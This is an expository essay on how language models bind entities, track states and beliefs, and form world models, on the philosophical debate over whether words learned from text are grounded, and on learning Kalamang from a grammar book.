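Even when nothing changes in a text, a model has to keep track of which details belong to whom. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses short texts that place one person, such as Alice, in the capital of France and another, such as Bob, in the capital of Thailand. A model that stored only a list of names and a list of countries could not determine which city Bob lives in. It also has to link Bob to Thailand, a step researchers call binding.

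They found that the model attaches the same kind of marker to both members of a pair. The vector for a country is roughly a sum of two parts:

vector = (which country) + (which pair)

The model gives "France" the marker for the first pair and "Thailand" the marker for the second. It gives each person's name a marker that matches their country's. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose marker matches his.

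If this is right, exchanging the markers of the two countries and leaving everything else alone should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The researchers estimated the difference between the markers by averaging over 500 texts, then added it to one country's vector and subtracted it from the other's. In LLaMA 30B, accuracy on questions about Alice fell from 99% to 0%, and on questions about Bob from 100% to 3%. When they also exchanged the names' markers, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

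The markers are also fairly general. With three pairs in the text, markers taken from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the sentences about countries, compared with 88% for the right markers and 33% for guessing. They worked better in larger models. Critics expected networks to lack this kind of structure, which keeps a fact separate from the record of whom it is about.

Models do more than number the pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports tests of nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on ten kinds of binding task. A pair's position identifies it well near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models supplement position with two other signals, one based on the word an item is paired with and one that points directly to the item.

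### No running record

Binding explains how a model could store the opening description of the boxes, but not how it takes account of later changes. The model might update the contents of every box after each instruction, as in the table above, or it might gather the information it needs only when it reaches a question.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models work out the contents of the box a question is about, but not the contents of the other boxes. The researchers trained probes on the vector at the last word before the answer, mainly in CodeLlama 13B, a model trained heavily on code. Probes trained to identify which of seven boxes each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only had to tell whether an object was in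 the box the question was about were right almost 90% of the time.

The model also appeared to combine all the relevant instructions at once rather than go through them in order. If it had gone through them in order, earlier layers should have represented the contents of the box before the last change, and later layers the contents after it, but the probes found no such sequence.

This has a drawback when a text removes an object from a box. The model marks the object in a way that lowers its score as a possible answer. A probe could read the removal more accurately at the box's number than at the object's name. But erasing the information at the number didn't change the answer, while erasing it at the name brought the object back. The model had the more useful information about which box the object had left, but it used the cruder marker, which in effect removes the object from the whole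 world the text describes.

That is enough for the original box test, in which no two objects are alike, but Tang and colleagues predicted it would fail in three other situations. They wrote 300 texts for each. The percentages are how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that it was not in | 84% | 49% |
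| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it into a box | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is a little unfair, because a reader might assume that the instruction was an error and the writer meant the other box. A mistake in the second is harder to excuse, because if two boxes each hold a pill and somebody takes one pill away, the other is still there. Erasing the marker corrected about three quarters of the mistakes of this kind, which confirms that the marker caused most of them.

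In the three-box example, the third situation would arise if the text continued, "Put the book into Box 3." A table handles this easily because it records only that the book is now in Box 3. A model that relies on the marker still has "book" marked as removed, so it needs a way to let the later instruction override the earlier one. The larger model almost always handled this correctly.

These results count against the idea that a language model keeps a situation model in the sense defined earlier, as a running record. But a transformer needs such a record less than a listener who hears a story once, because it can attend to any earlier word when a question comes. The models in this experiment also had to answer immediately. Tang and colleagues note that writing out intermediate steps improves tracking, and suggest that it does so by dividing the task into shorter stretches. When a model writes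 "Box 2 now contains the key", the record becomes part of the text, and the model can attend to it later. Many current models write out such steps before they answer, so the weakness matters less for them than one would expect from the table.

### What each character believes

Thompson's belief about his pocket differs from the facts, and a reader has to distinguish the two. Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief stories. In these stories, one person puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another person moves it. The child then has to say where the first person will look for it.

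Results for early language models were mixed. As Keller and Eisenmann recount, Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new false-belief stories to rule out memorised answers, and in 2024 he reported that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman had found that GPT-3.5 often failed after small changes. In one standard story, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, so a person who reads the label is misled. Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model still answered as if it were opaque. Pi and colleagues later showed that spelling out what a transparent bag lets people see removed many of these errors, so those errors had more to do with understanding transparent bags than with understanding beliefs.

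A model's answers alone can't show whether it followed a story or recognised the type of story. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) therefore traced how the 80-layer model Llama 3 70B keeps track of what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in it.

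The researchers found that the model numbers the characters, the containers and the drinks in order of appearance. It then answers in two steps:

1. At the word "coffee", it stores the numbers of the character and the container that go with that drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their numbers to find the matching entry. This gives it the number of the drink, "second", but not yet the word.
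2. It uses that number to look back to the second drink and copy the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback. It resembles a library catalogue, which gives a book's shelf number while the book stays on the shelf.

The researchers tested this account by intervening on the last word before the answer. They ran a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer is the first drink. They then copied the last word's vector from the second run into the first at different layers. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", which means the vector already contained the word "tea" itself. Copying it at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer".

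"Beer" is wrong for both stories. It makes sense only if the vector at that stage held the instruction to fetch the first drink, which in the original story was beer. A model that merely associated Carla with hot drinks would be unlikely to produce it. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the researchers used their account to predict this odd answer and the model produced it.

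The model uses a third lookback to track what characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model attaches a marker to that sentence and later uses it to retrieve information about Carla when the question is about Bob. When the researchers copied the vectors for such a sentence into a story that lacked one, the model's answer could change from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Because each story had only two characters, the researchers could not tell exactly what information the model retrieves.

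They found similar mechanisms in two other models, one of them with 405 billion weights. But they ran their experiments on 80 simple stories that the model already answered correctly, so the results show how it succeeds but don't measure how often. Thompson's change of mind is also more complicated than anything in these stories, because he infers from a boy's question that something may be wrong, rather than being told a fact or seeing an event.

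### Lasting models of a domain

A situation model describes one text and becomes useless when the next one starts. A world model represents how some part of the world is arranged and behaves, and a program can keep using it to make predictions in new situations. The question is whether a network that learns only to predict sequences acquires a world model.

The best-known evidence that a language model can keep track of a situation comes from the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on a grid and turn over the discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or shown a board. A probe could recover from the model's activations which squares held black or white discs. When the researchers altered the activations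 as if a disc had changed colour, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Drożdż and Heilbron point out that this worked even for positions that no real game could reach, so the model could not have been recalling games from its training data.

The probes that worked well in that experiment were not linear, so they might have been computing part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg removed most of that doubt in 2023. They found that the model, which predicts both players' moves in turn, records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe that looked for "mine" and "theirs" succeeded where one that looked for "black" and "white" had failed. A failed probe is therefore also weak evidence that a model lacks the information, because the researchers may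 have looked for it in the wrong terms. The same caution applies to the probes that found no record of the other boxes in CodeLlama.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something similar in ordinary language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), they ran Llama 2 models on the names of places and historical figures. Linear probes could estimate a place's latitude and longitude, or when a person lived, from the model's activations on the name. People write about neighbouring towns together and about contemporaries together, so arranging names this way could help a model predict text. The probe results don't settle whether the arrangement is about the real places. Coordinates alone also aren't enough to plan a journey, which requires knowing how the places connect.

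Two studies by Keyon Vafa and colleagues show how large that gap can be. In the first, from 2024, they trained transformers on taxi routes in New York. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly and could find valid routes between two points. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that these predictions implied, it included nonexistent streets that would have to pass over other streets. The models also handled detours badly. They had learned which turns usually follow which, and this was enough only while they stayed on the usual routes.

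The second study, in 2025, used the orbits of planets. A transformer learned to predict a planet's path accurately. Newton's law of gravity explains all such paths with one formula, in which the force falls with the square of the distance. But when the researchers trained the model further to predict the forces, the law that fitted its output was not Newton's. Planets' paths can be predicted well without Newton's law, using the ellipses Kepler described decades earlier. Kepler's description doesn't cover a falling apple, though, and a model that has learned only the shapes of orbits has the same limitation.

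Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that perfect next-token prediction does not imply a perfect internal model. The Othello result is compatible with this, because the legal moves in Othello depend on nearly every disc, and a network can hardly predict them well without representing the board. A taxi route can be predictable from the last few turns and the destination, and a false street in the network's internal map would rarely cause a mistake on the training data. The quality of the world model a network learns therefore depends on how often errors in that model would lead to wrong predictions on the training data.

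### From small models to large ones

The models of Othello, taxis and planets were small, and each was trained on a single kind of sequence. A large language model is trained on rules, maps and physics textbooks as well as examples, so it could state Newton's law even if predicting orbits would not have taught it the law. It could likewise have a usable map of New York despite the taxi model's failures. Even given the success with Othello, a large model may not represent every game or city in its training data, because any one game is a tiny part of that data and the model uses the same weights for everything else.

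In 2025 Belinda Li, who had led the work on beakers, and her colleagues trained transformers to follow a series of rearrangements of objects. These models learned to combine the changes step by step through their layers. Tang and colleagues looked for the same method in ordinary language models on the box test and did not find it. They suspect the difference comes from the wording. Ordinary instructions name the object each time, so a model can often succeed by collecting the names, and pretraining does little to make it learn the more careful method. A transformer can therefore learn to track successive changes, but training on ordinary text does not guarantee that it will.

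Larger models have some of these abilities more reliably. Binding markers worked better in them, and the 70-billion-weight model made fewer mistakes about removed objects than the 13-billion-weight one. It still lost track of the second pill in 27% of cases. Few stories would expose this mistake, because writers seldom remove one of two identical things from a place and then ask about the other.

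## Whether words learned from text refer to anything

A language model can keep track of a coin moved from box to box in a story, whether or not its word "coin" has any connection with real coins. Grounding is whatever provides that connection, such as perception, action or a community's use of the word. Several well-known arguments conclude that a system that only handles text cannot have grounding. They rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

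### The Chinese room

The philosopher Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, attacked the idea that running the right program is enough to have a mind. He imagines that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. Searle knows no Chinese and could not tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He then gets a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. More symbols arrive, and the rules tell him which ones to send back. The people outside take these exchanges for questions and answers about a story, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument has three steps:

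1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. Searle follows such rules in the room and does not understand Chinese.
3. So following the rules is not enough for understanding.

Searle accepted that a machine could understand. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* concludes that only machines can think, specifically brains and machines with the same causal powers. He denied only that a program could supply those powers by itself.

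The argument also needs the premise that if the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else there does either. Critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room, and that he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Readers tend to agree with this because they can imagine a man with a rulebook, but it is much harder to imagine him doing what a language model does. At one multiplication a second, he would need more than 2,000 years to produce a single token from a model with 70 billion weights. Intuitions about him are therefore weak evidence about what a language model does.

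Even if Searle was right, his argument predicts no failure, because the room gives perfect answers. That would be enough for machine reading.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises it with his comparison to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The entry for "horse" contains only more Chinese words, and so do the entries for those words. The learner can look up words forever without finding out which animal the first one names.

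Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to perception and build the rest from them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

His argument depends on the premise that no number of relations among symbols can settle what the symbols stand for. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill disputed this in 2022, arguing that meaning comes largely from how concepts relate to each other and that language models capture many of these relations. This is plausible for words like "justice" and "although", since there is nothing to point at. It is less plausible for "horse", because a person could know everything the dictionary says about horses and still not recognise one.

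Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that the relations among human concepts depend on experience and social practice, so a model that copies those relations would not have the same meanings. But Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning has to include this background, so the reply mostly restates the disagreement.

Anders Søgaard objects that reference can probably be learned from raw text, because the statistical relations among words are similar across languages and even resemble those among images. Someone with a map could identify twenty unnamed cities from only the distances between them. Likewise, the relations among Chinese words might match the relations among photographs closely enough for a learner to pair the words with the photographs.

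*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, proposing that grounding requires only the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way. The causal condition rules out patterns that match the world by chance. The list of distances, for example, is about real cities because somebody measured how far apart they are.

But the person with the list still needs a map, and Harnad's learner has only the dictionary. Søgaard's point shows that a text contains enough structure to make its words easy to ground once a learner can also see, but it is less clear that the words refer to anything before then.

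### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between a form and the intent somebody uses it to communicate. Understanding, for them, is working out that intent from the form. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window, which is not part of language.

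They argue that a relation cannot be learned from one side alone. A language model's training data contain forms but not the intents behind them or the things they are about, so the model cannot learn the relation.

"Climbing towards NLU", a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, and illustrates this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

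- In small talk, the octopus does well. These messages are mainly social, so it is enough to produce the kind of thing B used to say.
- A then invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. The octopus does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It has noticed that B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" in reply to similar messages, so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply.
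- Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because the task requires it to connect words with real objects and reason about them.

The octopus story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has not held up well. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice. The octopus had read only the messages of two people, who had presumably never discussed bears. Current models are trained on what hunters and park rangers wrote about bears, which lets them give advice without any direct experience of the animals. Some of the octopus's trouble therefore came from how little it had read.

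This also weakens the point that A supplies all the meaning. A supplies the meaning of "Cool idea, great job!", which would fit almost any message. But if a reply describes a weapon that A did not know how to make, and the weapon works, the reply contained information about sticks and bears that A lacked. That information came from people who had dealt with sticks and bears, which raises the question of whether meaning can come from them too.

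The claim about meaning depends partly on the kind of meaning involved. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates the argument to an older distinction between what a sentence means in the language, or its standing meaning, and what a speaker means by it. Someone who finds an unsigned note saying "The bridge is closed" understands the sentence but may not know who wrote it or why. A model might learn the standing meanings of sentences without having access to anyone's intentions. Bender and Koller deny that it can learn either kind of meaning, because standing meanings also connect sentences to things outside language.

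They present this conclusion as a matter of principle, so no experiment on a model could overturn it. Ellie Pavlick thinks the question is empirical. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, she considers it premature to object that models lack symbols or grounding before researchers understand the models' internal representations. Christopher Potts and colleagues took a similar view in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They found it far from obvious that foundation models could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why the models could not.

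Researchers have since used probes and interventions to gather some of the evidence Pavlick asked for, but whether a model's internal map of cities refers to the actual cities also depends on what reference requires.

### What a perfect learner could recover

Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on Java programs from GitHub but never shown what happens when they run. Critics pointed out that code often contains tests. A programmer may set x to 3 and then add a line asserting that x equals 3. Programmers expect their assertions to hold, so the text contains evidence of what the code does. Ordinary statements provide similar evidence, since people are more likely to say what they believe than what they don't.

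In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a perfect learner could learn about meaning by asking whether two expressions have the same value in a given context and always getting the right answer. To succeed, the learner must represent expressions in a way that shows which ones have the same value in every context.

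A learner can provably work out which expressions are equal if each expression has the same value everywhere. It puts all possible expressions in a fixed order, shortest first, and labels each one with the first expression equal to it. In arithmetic, "2+2" and "3+1" both get the label "4", so the learner gets every equality right without knowing what a number is.

The method can fail when an expression's value depends on its context, as with pronouns and program variables. Merrill and colleagues constructed programs that test whether a number *n* is less than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. If the learner tries every *n* up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes, it cannot tell whether M is 1,001 or infinite. The same problem arises however high the learner goes, so no finite number of questions is enough.

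This limit is real, but it has little to do with text. A person who could only run the program on chosen numbers would face the same problem, because finite evidence cannot settle a question about infinitely many cases. The proof also requires the learner to be right in every case. If *n* cannot go above a million, the learner can find where the answers change, if they do, with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold there.

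A second line of work is about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions about speakers, one can work out which sentences entail which from the probabilities of texts.

Their simplest case assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose equal numbers of speakers believe that John has one, two and three cats, and that they can say only that he has at least one, at least two or at least three. Among speakers who have just said "at least two", the next sentence is:

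| Next sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| John has at least one cat | 43% |
| John has at least two cats | 43% |
| John has at least three cats | 13% |

After saying "at least two", a speaker is exactly as likely to add "at least one" as to repeat "at least two", because everyone who believes there are at least two also believes there is at least one. "At least three" is less likely, because only some of these speakers believe it. The theorem states that a second sentence is as likely as a repetition of the first exactly when the first entails the second. Someone could therefore discover this entailment by counting sentences, without ever having seen the things they describe.

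Real people do not talk like this, since they try to be informative. The main theorem therefore assumes speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of saying it. For them, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text starts with x followed by y, and $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x, and the right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. If the two sides are equal, the listener learns as little from y after x as from hearing y a second time.

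Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculated that estimating these probabilities by counting would take about ten billion sentences, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, for sentences four words long, and about ten million times as many for sentences ten words long. A language model might need less text, because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On general collections of sentence pairs, the models' probabilities distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. A sentence entailed by the previous one was more likely than other sentences, not less. Models that predicted text better also did better on this reversed test. Only some special cases,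 such as sentences built with "and" or "or", fitted the original theory.

The explanation seems to be that people repeat themselves. In Wikipedia, 0.24% of the sentences sampled followed logically from the five before them, and in one collection of news articles 1.88% did. By the researchers' reasoning, speakers who avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 22,000. The theory left out the fact that people often restate a point when they explain it.

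Prediction therefore teaches models something about entailment, although part of the result could arise because a sentence and its consequences usually share a topic. But entailment connects sentences only to each other. If everyone swapped the words "cat" and "dog", "at least two cats" would still entail "at least one cat". These results support the view that meaning lies in relations among concepts, but leave open how a word comes to refer to cats.

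### Inheriting reference from other people

People often refer to things they have never encountered, such as Napoleon or electrons. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained how names can do this through a chain of use. Someone names a person, others learn the name and pass it on, and later speakers use it to refer to that person even if they know almost nothing about him.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they argue that a model's input consists of words with a history of referring to things, not bare strings. If reference depends more on that history than on what a speaker knows or has seen, a model's words may refer too. In a later paper, Steffen Koch defends this view for names and some general terms.

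On this view, the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus could not recognise one. That answers the claim that its messages are about nothing, but it would not help A. Someone who has only heard the word "quark" can ask about quarks but cannot build a particle detector. Referring to something in this way requires little knowledge of it, and knowledge is much of what people want from a reader.

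The chain linking a model to earlier speakers may also be incomplete, because Kripke held that a person who takes over a name must intend to use it for whatever those speakers used it for. An ant that happened to trace "Napoleon" in the sand would not be referring to him. A model is much more closely connected to past uses of the name than the ant is, but whether it can intend anything is still disputed.

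Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that people use the word "grounding" for several different connections. Rhee describes five, which the word "coconut" can illustrate:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Coconut" stands for coconuts |
| Sensorimotor | Words and perception or action | Knowing how a coconut looks and how to crack one |
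| Relational | Words and other words | Knowing that a coconut is a fruit |
| Communicative | The people in a conversation | Checking that both mean the same coconut |
| Epistemic | Words and stored knowledge | Looking up where coconuts grow |

Text gives a model much of the relational kind of grounding. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks sensorimotor grounding, and they infer that it also lacks referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière reject that inference because they do not think a system needs direct contact with a thing to refer to it. They also deny that relations among words are enough for reference.

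Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected for doing so. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but trees did not evolve them to do that, so the rings meet only the first condition. A state in a language model could meet both if training preserved it because it helped the model give true answers. Pretraining does not favour truth, so Coelho Mollo and Millière give a role to later training on human judgements. They think pretraining alone may sometimes be enough in limited domains.

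Floridi and colleagues reject this conclusion. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the arrows between them, to compare how a person and a model arrive at a claim about the world. A person can interpret texts, and also has a direct arrow to the world through experience. The model's route goes from a prompt through tokens and weights to an output, which a human user then interprets, and includes no direct arrow to the world. They conclude that models get around the grounding problem by using text that people have already grounded, and that any internal state that tracks the world does so only because the people who wrote the text tracked it.

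The diagram makes their position precise but does not prove it, because they chose to leave out the arrow from the model to the world, and whether it belongs there is the point in dispute. Their own examples also create a difficulty. They say that people can form a connection with Paris by reading documents by others who have one. If reading can give that connection to a person who has never been to France, they need to explain why it cannot give it to a model. They answer that people already have bodies, a life of experience and a responsibility to justify what they say. That difference is clear, but their argument works only if it is essential.

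Rhee accepts nearly all of the same facts, including that models do not perceive, remember events or take responsibility for what they write, but draws a milder conclusion. Rhee thinks it is misleading to treat reference as a link between one word and one object, because nobody can inspect such a link in another person's mind. People judge that someone is talking about Paris because that person can tell it from Paris, Texas, connect it with the Louvre, answer questions about it and accept corrections. Rhee calls this organised pattern of abilities a referential profile.

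Human writing contains many traces of such profiles, and training encodes them in patterns of weights and activations. To continue "The Louvre is located in", a model has to use the profile of Paris, France, rather than that of Paris, Texas. Rhee concludes that models may have a kind of reference that derives from human use of language and differs from human reference.

Unlike the chain of use alone, this account explains how an inherited word can guide what a model does. Its weakness is that the evidence for a profile is mostly skilled use of words, which Harnad argued is not enough. Rhee would reply that people have no other public evidence about each other. The two sides now nearly agree on what models do and where their abilities come from. They differ mainly on whether something that comes entirely from other people should be called reference.

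### Adding images, tools and action

Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained purely to predict strings. It does not cover many current models, because developers also train them on images and reward them for completing tasks.

Suppose the octopus receives captioned photographs with the messages. It can now learn which things people call coconuts and pick one out of a new picture, which Bender and Koller said it could not do from the messages alone. Floridi and colleagues object that a photograph is still a representation that people made. They argue that a model that connects "Paris" with a group of pixels has connected two representations without connecting either to the city. They make the same objection about robots, which process sensor data.

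Searle had answered a similar proposal in 1980, arguing that if some of the symbols entering the room came from a camera, the man inside would just have more symbols to handle. But human eyes also convert light into nerve signals, and no part of the brain sees a coconut directly. If processing signals from a sensor rules out grounding, it seems to rule out grounding for people too. Floridi and colleagues reply that human perception is a continuous bodily engagement with the world, but admit that philosophers still disagree about whether a machine could achieve it through richer sensing.

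Experiments suggest that images help models link words to what they refer to, but only partly. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that a matching scene made a model assign the right word a higher probability than word statistics alone would explain. Certain attention heads in the middle layers carried the information from the scene, and disabling some of them made the predictions worse. Jones, Bergen and Trott reported in 2024 that models trained on images were sensitive to some visual features but differed from people on others, such as what someone could do with an object.

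A language model that can act gets feedback on what it does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use what they learn to adjust how they act. A program called a harness runs the model in a loop, passes its commands to tools and returns the results. An octopus that could act and observe the effects could try to build the catapult and find out that it had misunderstood "rope". In 2023 Carta and colleagues trained language models by trial and error in interactive environments, which improved the match between the models' words and actions there.

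The case for grounding is strongest for words about things inside computers. Bender and Koller allow that people can communicate about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and file systems. An agent that deletes a file called "budget", lists the folder and sees that the file has gone has acted on the thing the word refers to. The file is itself digital, so it would be odd to object that the agent has met only a digital representation of it. Training that includes running code likewise supplies the link between programs and their results that was missing from the Java example. For words like "file" and "function", current agents appear to have the contact with referents that the octopus lacked. This does not extend to words like "coconut", and it does not answer Searle, who thought no program could understand anything, however it was connected to the world.

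### What researchers believe

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues reported survey answers from 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language. Each had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of these researchers, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". When the statement also allowed training on other data, such as images and sensor readings, 67% agreed.

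The question was therefore about what a future model could do, not whether the models of 2022 understood anything. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the word means. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed with the statement about text, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans were overrepresented, so a more balanced sample might have produced a majority against it.

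In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers, including some from fields such as neuroscience and cognitive science, between November 2024 and January 2025. Asked which abilities current systems lacked, only 36% of respondents ticked language understanding. Højer and colleagues interpret this as a change from the even split in 2022.

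Opinion may well have changed, but the two figures are hard to compare. The later survey asked about existing systems, and respondents who left a box unticked did not necessarily think that a system has the ability. For example, only 53% ticked embodiment as missing, although a chatbot has no body.

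## What a model learns from a book

The practical reason for wanting machines to read was to let them learn from books. Researchers can test whether a language model learns from a book without settling whether the model's words refer to anything. Either someone puts the book in the model's input along with a question, or a developer trains the model on it.

Putting a book in a model's input is like giving the model an open-book exam. The weights don't change, and attention lets the model draw directly on the book's tokens when it answers a question. The exact wording remains available until the session ends, but the next conversation starts without it.

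Training a model on a book resembles studying for a closed-book exam. The model learns to predict the book's tokens, as in pretraining. Afterwards it no longer has the text, only many small changes to weights that also store everything else it has learned. These changes last and benefit every later user. But the model cannot reread a passage, so it has to recall the right fact with only the question as a cue.

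### Translating from a grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua. Ruder notes in *true zero shot mt* that it is essentially absent from the text used for pretraining, so a model must learn it from the input in order to translate it. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues used Kalamang to build a test called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). The model receives a 500-page grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, and has to translate new sentences between Kalamang and English. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) reports that early models did fairly well but did not match a person who spoke no Kalamang and had the same materials.

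A grammar book contains explanations and examples. An explanation might be that the ending *-at* marks the object of a verb. An example is a sentence with its translation, such as one in which a dog (*bal*) eats a fish (*sor-at*). In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) gave the two separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters and words it shared with a correct one.

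| What the model received | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| No material | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book but provided almost all the benefit. The whole book beat them only for translation into Kalamang. Most of that lead disappeared when the researchers formatted the examples neatly and added a word-by-word English version, which raised the examples' score to 33.7. Across all conditions, scores closely followed how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in the prompt. A small translation model that the researchers trained on the examples for an hour scored 34.2 into Kalamang, level with Gemini given the whole book.

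Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that models use grammatical explanations to translate. The explanations alone doubled the score for translating into Kalamang, but some of that gain may come from words quoted in passing. The book may also partly explain the result, because its author was describing Kalamang for linguists rather than teaching it to beginners.

In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) got clearer results with languages that no model could have seen. They disguised French and Latin with a cipher that replaces letters with other letters or pairs of letters, which makes the words unrecognisable but keeps the endings regular. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the dictionary entries it needed, plus either a grammar excerpt or only the translated examples from that excerpt. Only an exact match counted as fully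 correct.

When the model wrote out its reasoning, it correctly translated 9.5% of phrases into the new languages when given the grammar, 1.8% when given the examples and none when given only the dictionary. For simple plurals, such as "the corals", it got 66% right with the grammar and 15% with the examples. So the model did use the grammar's explanations. But it got only 8% right when a phrase also needed a verb form, and 2% or less when it needed an adjective too.

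The researchers then trained the model on worked solutions for languages based on French. Its average score rose from 9.5% to 62.9%, even though every test phrase came in a new cipher. On the languages based on Latin, which they had left out of training, it still got less than 1% right. The model had learned to apply rules like those of French, but not to use whatever grammar it was given.

Petty and colleagues tested GPT-5, a stronger model, on invented languages that they defined entirely by rules. Each rule pairs a pattern in one language with a pattern in the other. Their illustration uses English and Japanese:

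Verb phrase → ⟨verb + object, object + verb⟩

With this rule and a few word entries, "I open the box" becomes "watashi wa hako wo akemasu", which has the verb at the end. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, roughly what a human language needs, and also fell when sentences exceeded about 20 words.

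Changing the word order between the two languages made hardly any difference. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing one or leaving one untranslated. GPT-5 could evidently apply an abstract rule about word order but had more trouble finding the right entry among thousands. That fits Aycock's finding that vocabulary matters most, but not the stronger conclusion that models cannot use a grammar.

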